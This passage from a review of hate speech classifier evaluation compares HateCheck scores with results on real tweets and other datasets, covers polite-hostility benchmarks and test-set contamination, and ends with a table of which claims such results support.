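| Portuguese | 86.6 | 85.8 | 94.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Spanish | 85.3 | 82.3 | 96.0 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 34.1 |

Across all models, the average was 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the tweets. Much of the difference again comes from how common hate is in each test, since ranking texts at random would score about 69% on the English HateCheck.

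The order of the systems within each test is more informative. In all six languages, the system that did best on HateCheck also did best on real tweets, but the order below first place changed. A prompted model beat the open classifier on HateCheck in four languages, but no prompted model beat it on the tweets in any language. Together with Ghorbanpour and colleagues' results, this suggests that functional suites overstate how well small prompted models perform relative to trained classifiers.

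One reason all systems perform poorly on real tweets is that offensive but non-hateful tweets greatly outnumber hateful ones. They were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language, and made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best models scored highest. HateCheck has the opposite balance, with about 20 hateful cases for every one that abuses an individual or an unprotected group. The definitions of hate also differ. Tonneau and colleagues include attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in the German tweets. A classifier that followed HateCheck's definition would be marked wrong for not flagging these attacks.

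### Perspective on four existing datasets

*Lost in Moderation* also ran the commercial services on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Perspective's error rates varied considerably with the kind of text.

| Dataset | Texts | Missed | Wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, mostly explicit | 20.9% | 3.3% | 97.2% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, mostly explicit | 20.6% | 42.3% | 70.2% |
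| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Posts with implied stereotypes | 55.0% | 21.8% | 73.9% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written implicit hate | 75.4% | 1.2% | 82.9% |

HateCheck would not have led anyone to expect the result in the last row. In 2020, Perspective caught 85% of HateCheck's cases of implicit derogation, such as "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo", which names the group and makes a crude comparison. One ToxiGen sentence instead links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using an insult. Perspective may also have changed between 2020 and the tests in 2024.

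The decision threshold accounts for part of the 75.4% miss rate. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, and its AUC was higher there than on HateXplain or the Social Bias Inference Corpus. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

Some ToxiGen labels are also doubtful. When the two researchers reviewed a sample of Perspective's misses from ToxiGen and HateXplain, they judged 11% harmless and were unsure about another 12%. Label errors on that scale can't explain a miss rate of three in four.

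Results on a dataset of real comments can mislead as easily as results on a suite. Jigsaw reported AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, but *Lost in Moderation* found a similar score only on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw itself had published.

### What short, explicit sentences leave out

HateCheck's mix of cases differs greatly from the mix of errors in these datasets. About 30% of its hateful cases test altered spellings and 5% test implicit derogation. Among the misses the researchers sorted, altered spellings accounted for at most 3% at any service and implicit hate for 19% to 28%. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar term, whereas HateCheck's templates name the group. ToxiGen was built around implicit hate, so these shares don't describe the errors on any real platform. They do show that a classifier can score high on HateCheck overall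 and still make many errors of a kind the suite hardly tests.

**Conversation.** HateCheck's cases can be understood on their own, whereas many replies depend on the posts they answer. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of a tweet that answers another user with "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", which may or may not be hateful. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, studied a different kind of moderation, testing a commercial detector of fraud and bullying in a study commissioned by an outside company. The results suggest that longer exchanges are harder for classifiers. The detector caught 92.7% of harmful single messages but 87.7% of harmful conversations, and it wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless messages and 3.1% of harmless conversations.

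**Dialect and mixed languages.** Dialect explained 5% to 7% of the sorted false positives at four of the five services. HateCheck has no tests of dialect, so passing it doesn't show how a classifier treats speakers of African-American English. Mixing languages doesn't always make harmful messages harder to detect. Tuzhykov's detector caught 97.9% of harmful messages in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 88.6% in English. There were fewer than 50 such messages, and none tested hate speech as a category, so a tester still has to check each mixture directly.

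HateCheck's vocabulary is fixed, so results on it may not carry over to posts that use newer slang. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on HateCheck and on two tests of changing language. The first test used Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and the second used 341 pairs of sentences in which a recently coined word replaced an older one. The HateCheck ranking had a correlation of −0.27 with the ranking on the first test and −0.07 with the ranking on the second. Both 90% intervals include zero, but their upper ends, 0.13 and 0.32, make a strong positive relationship unlikely.

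It is less clear that new language caused the models' errors. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on posts from 2017 to 0.60 on posts from 2022. The published scores imply that the share of hateful posts also fell, from about half to about 29%. With unchanged error rates, that shift alone would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64. The sentence pairs isolate the new words better, and six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs. But only about 6% of those sentences seem to have been hateful, so the test provides little evidence about new slurs.

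HateCheck's seven groups leave out Jews and Asian people, among others, and the English suite doesn't test for hate based on caste, which Tonneau and colleagues found in Indian tweets. Even for the groups it covers, equal scores may not carry over to subtler hate. Perspective scored almost equally for all seven on HateCheck, but on ToxiGen its scores on a per-group version of AUC ranged from 90% for women to 75% for black people and 73% for LGBTQIA+ people. ToxiGen's sentences differ between groups, so some of the gap may reflect harder sentences instead of bias.

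### Hostility argued in polite terms

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) built *SoftHateBench*, a benchmark for hostility that appears as a reasonable argument. They used a language model to extract the conclusion of each hateful post in existing datasets, for example that a group should be expelled. Their system then worked backwards from the conclusion to generate a widely shared value and a claim about the group that together lead to it. The finished text leaves the reader to infer the conclusion from the value and the claim, as in "Groups that increase crime harm the community" followed by "[IDENTITY] increase crime in our town".

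The benchmark has 4,745 of these texts about 28 groups, and each text has two harder versions. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference. The other rewrites the argument as an ordinary-looking social media post, with disclaimers and no group name. The table shows the percentage of texts flagged as hateful. Its last row shows the percentage of 500 sampled texts of each kind in which annotators agreed they could recognise a hostile view.

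| System | Original post | Polite argument | Coded group name | Ordinary-looking post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Upheld by annotators | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The main results include no harmless controls, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. Faulty texts also account for some of the decline. If annotators confirm the labels of only 64% of the ordinary-looking posts, GPT-5-mini's score of 49.8% could be as high as 78% on the valid ones. Faulty texts can't explain why HateRoBERTa, an older type of classifier fine-tuned on hate speech, fails almost completely.

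Su and colleagues then added the missing step of the argument to the text, and Qwen3-4B's detection of the ordinary-looking posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models recognise hostility but fail to make the inference. That may be right, but the added step can be a plain accusation, such as that the group harms the community, and a model might flag the post for that sentence alone.

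Su and colleagues describe these texts as "policy-compliant", so a classifier that enforces a platform's current rules may be right to leave many of them up. The hardest categories were politics and social class, where hostile arguments most resemble ordinary debate. A platform should first decide whether it wants to remove such arguments, then test for them with harmless policy arguments as controls. The benchmark does show that a classifier's success at catching open abuse is poor evidence that it will catch the same hostility in polite form. The strongest models it tested are older than those that now score above 95 on HateCheck, so the newer models' rates have yet to be measured.

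### Have the models already seen the test cases?

A model trained on HateCheck's cases could score well without having the abilities the suite tests. Röttger and colleagues published every case and annotation on GitHub, and other datasets contain copies. HateModerate, for example, draws on HateCheck, as *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) notes. Language models train on text collected from the web, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that C4, a training collection, contained other benchmarks' test sets copied from GitHub.

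There is little direct evidence on whether models saw HateCheck during training. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* could rule this out only for Flan-T5, because there was no clear information about the training data of Llama-3 or Mistral. Flan-T5 also had the lowest score of the three, which is consistent with the other two having seen HateCheck but equally consistent with Flan-T5 being the weakest model.

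All four of Wang and Song's models shared 26 mistakes, which is evidence against simple memorisation because a model reproducing the published labels would have got those cases right. Familiar wording could still have helped the models on other cases.

When a developer makes the training data public, searching it can help show whether it contains the test cases. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four open collections for documents that contained the full text of test examples. This method misses copies with small changes. For HateCheck it could also produce false alarms, because a sentence like "I love immigrants" can appear on the web without having come from the suite. Finding the sentence next to its label would be stronger evidence that the suite was in the training data.

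Fresh cases offer a more practical check:

1. Write new templates for each behaviour, at about the same difficulty as the old ones, and have annotators confirm the labels.
2. Run the old and new cases on the model under suspicion.
3. Run both sets on a classifier that can't have seen the suite, such as a BERT model fine-tuned only on older tweets.

The third step matters because a lower score on the new cases may only mean that they are harder. If a recent model falls from 98% to 90% on plain derogation while BERT stays at 88%, leakage is a likely explanation. If BERT also falls by eight points, the new cases are probably harder. The comparison works only for behaviours that the older classifier handles reasonably well, because a classifier that already fails nearly every case has little room to fall.

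Putting new groups into HateCheck's old templates, as Willats and colleagues did for another purpose, takes less work but is less convincing because most of each sentence stays familiar. Machine-written cases have a similar problem. Tuzhykov's detector caught 93.6% of the harmful texts written by Claude and 89.5% of those by Gemini, the two models that wrote nearly all of the benchmark, but only 19 of 28 from a third model, Qwen. Fresh cases should therefore come from several sources, preferably including people.

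Regenerating a whole benchmark can also show which findings still hold. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a collection of machine-written hate speech by running similar prompts on old and new language models. They confirmed the original study's overall findings about detectors' weaknesses but concluded that the study had slightly overstated those weaknesses because of bias in the data.

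Keeping the new cases private delays their leaking into training data but doesn't rule it out. *TRUCE* (2024) warns of indirect leakage, which happens when a tester sends private cases to a hosted model whose provider's terms allow training on users' inputs. Testers should choose terms that forbid this and replace some cases after each round.

Until someone runs a check of this kind, a near-perfect score such as GPT-6 Sol's 97.6 on HateCheck could reflect ability, familiarity with the test cases, or both. Failures are less ambiguous, because prior exposure to the cases and their labels would normally raise a score. A model that still fails the negation cases probably does have trouble with negation.

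### Why testers still need artificial sentences

Despite these gaps, templates are a useful addition to real posts because they let a tester change one thing at a time, though this control makes their sentences short and repetitive. Real datasets differ in many ways at once. Civil Comments and ToxiGen, for example, differ in length, origin, explicitness and label quality, and nobody can tell from Perspective's miss rates how much each difference contributed.

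Real posts also contain too few examples of most behaviours. Tonneau and colleagues' samples of 20,000 random tweets contained an average of about 140 hateful tweets each, spread over all targets and forms of expression. Such a sample might include no negated hate against disabled people.

A suite's harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so the false positive rate on them can greatly overstate the rate on ordinary posts. Tuzhykov's detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless texts made by minimally editing harmful ones, 1.3% of other harmless messages on the same topics, and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can make a detector look better on a suite than it would on real posts if harmful messages are rarer there. On the English bullying cases, about half of which were harmful, 98% of the detector's flags were correct. If only 1% of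 messages were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, about a third of its flags would be correct.

### Which claims the results support

The claims a tester can make depend on which texts the classifier was tested on. The table is for cases where annotators have confirmed the labels under the definition the classifier is meant to apply.

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
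| It fails most cases of one behaviour. | It misreads sentences of this kind. | It often makes this mistake on the platform. |
| It passes every case of one behaviour. | It handles these templates and probably close variants. | It handles the behaviour in any wording or context. |
| Its error rates are equal across groups in shared templates. | It treats these groups alike in these sentences. | It protects them equally from implied or coded hate. |
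| It has a higher total than a rival. | It makes fewer errors on this mix of cases. | It will make fewer errors on real posts. |
| It does as well on fresh private cases as on public ones. | Memorised cases probably don't explain its score. | It will do as well on posts unlike those cases. |
| It does well on a large labelled random sample of a platform's posts. | Its overall error rates are low for that platform, language and period. | It handles rare behaviours, other platforms or next year's slang. |
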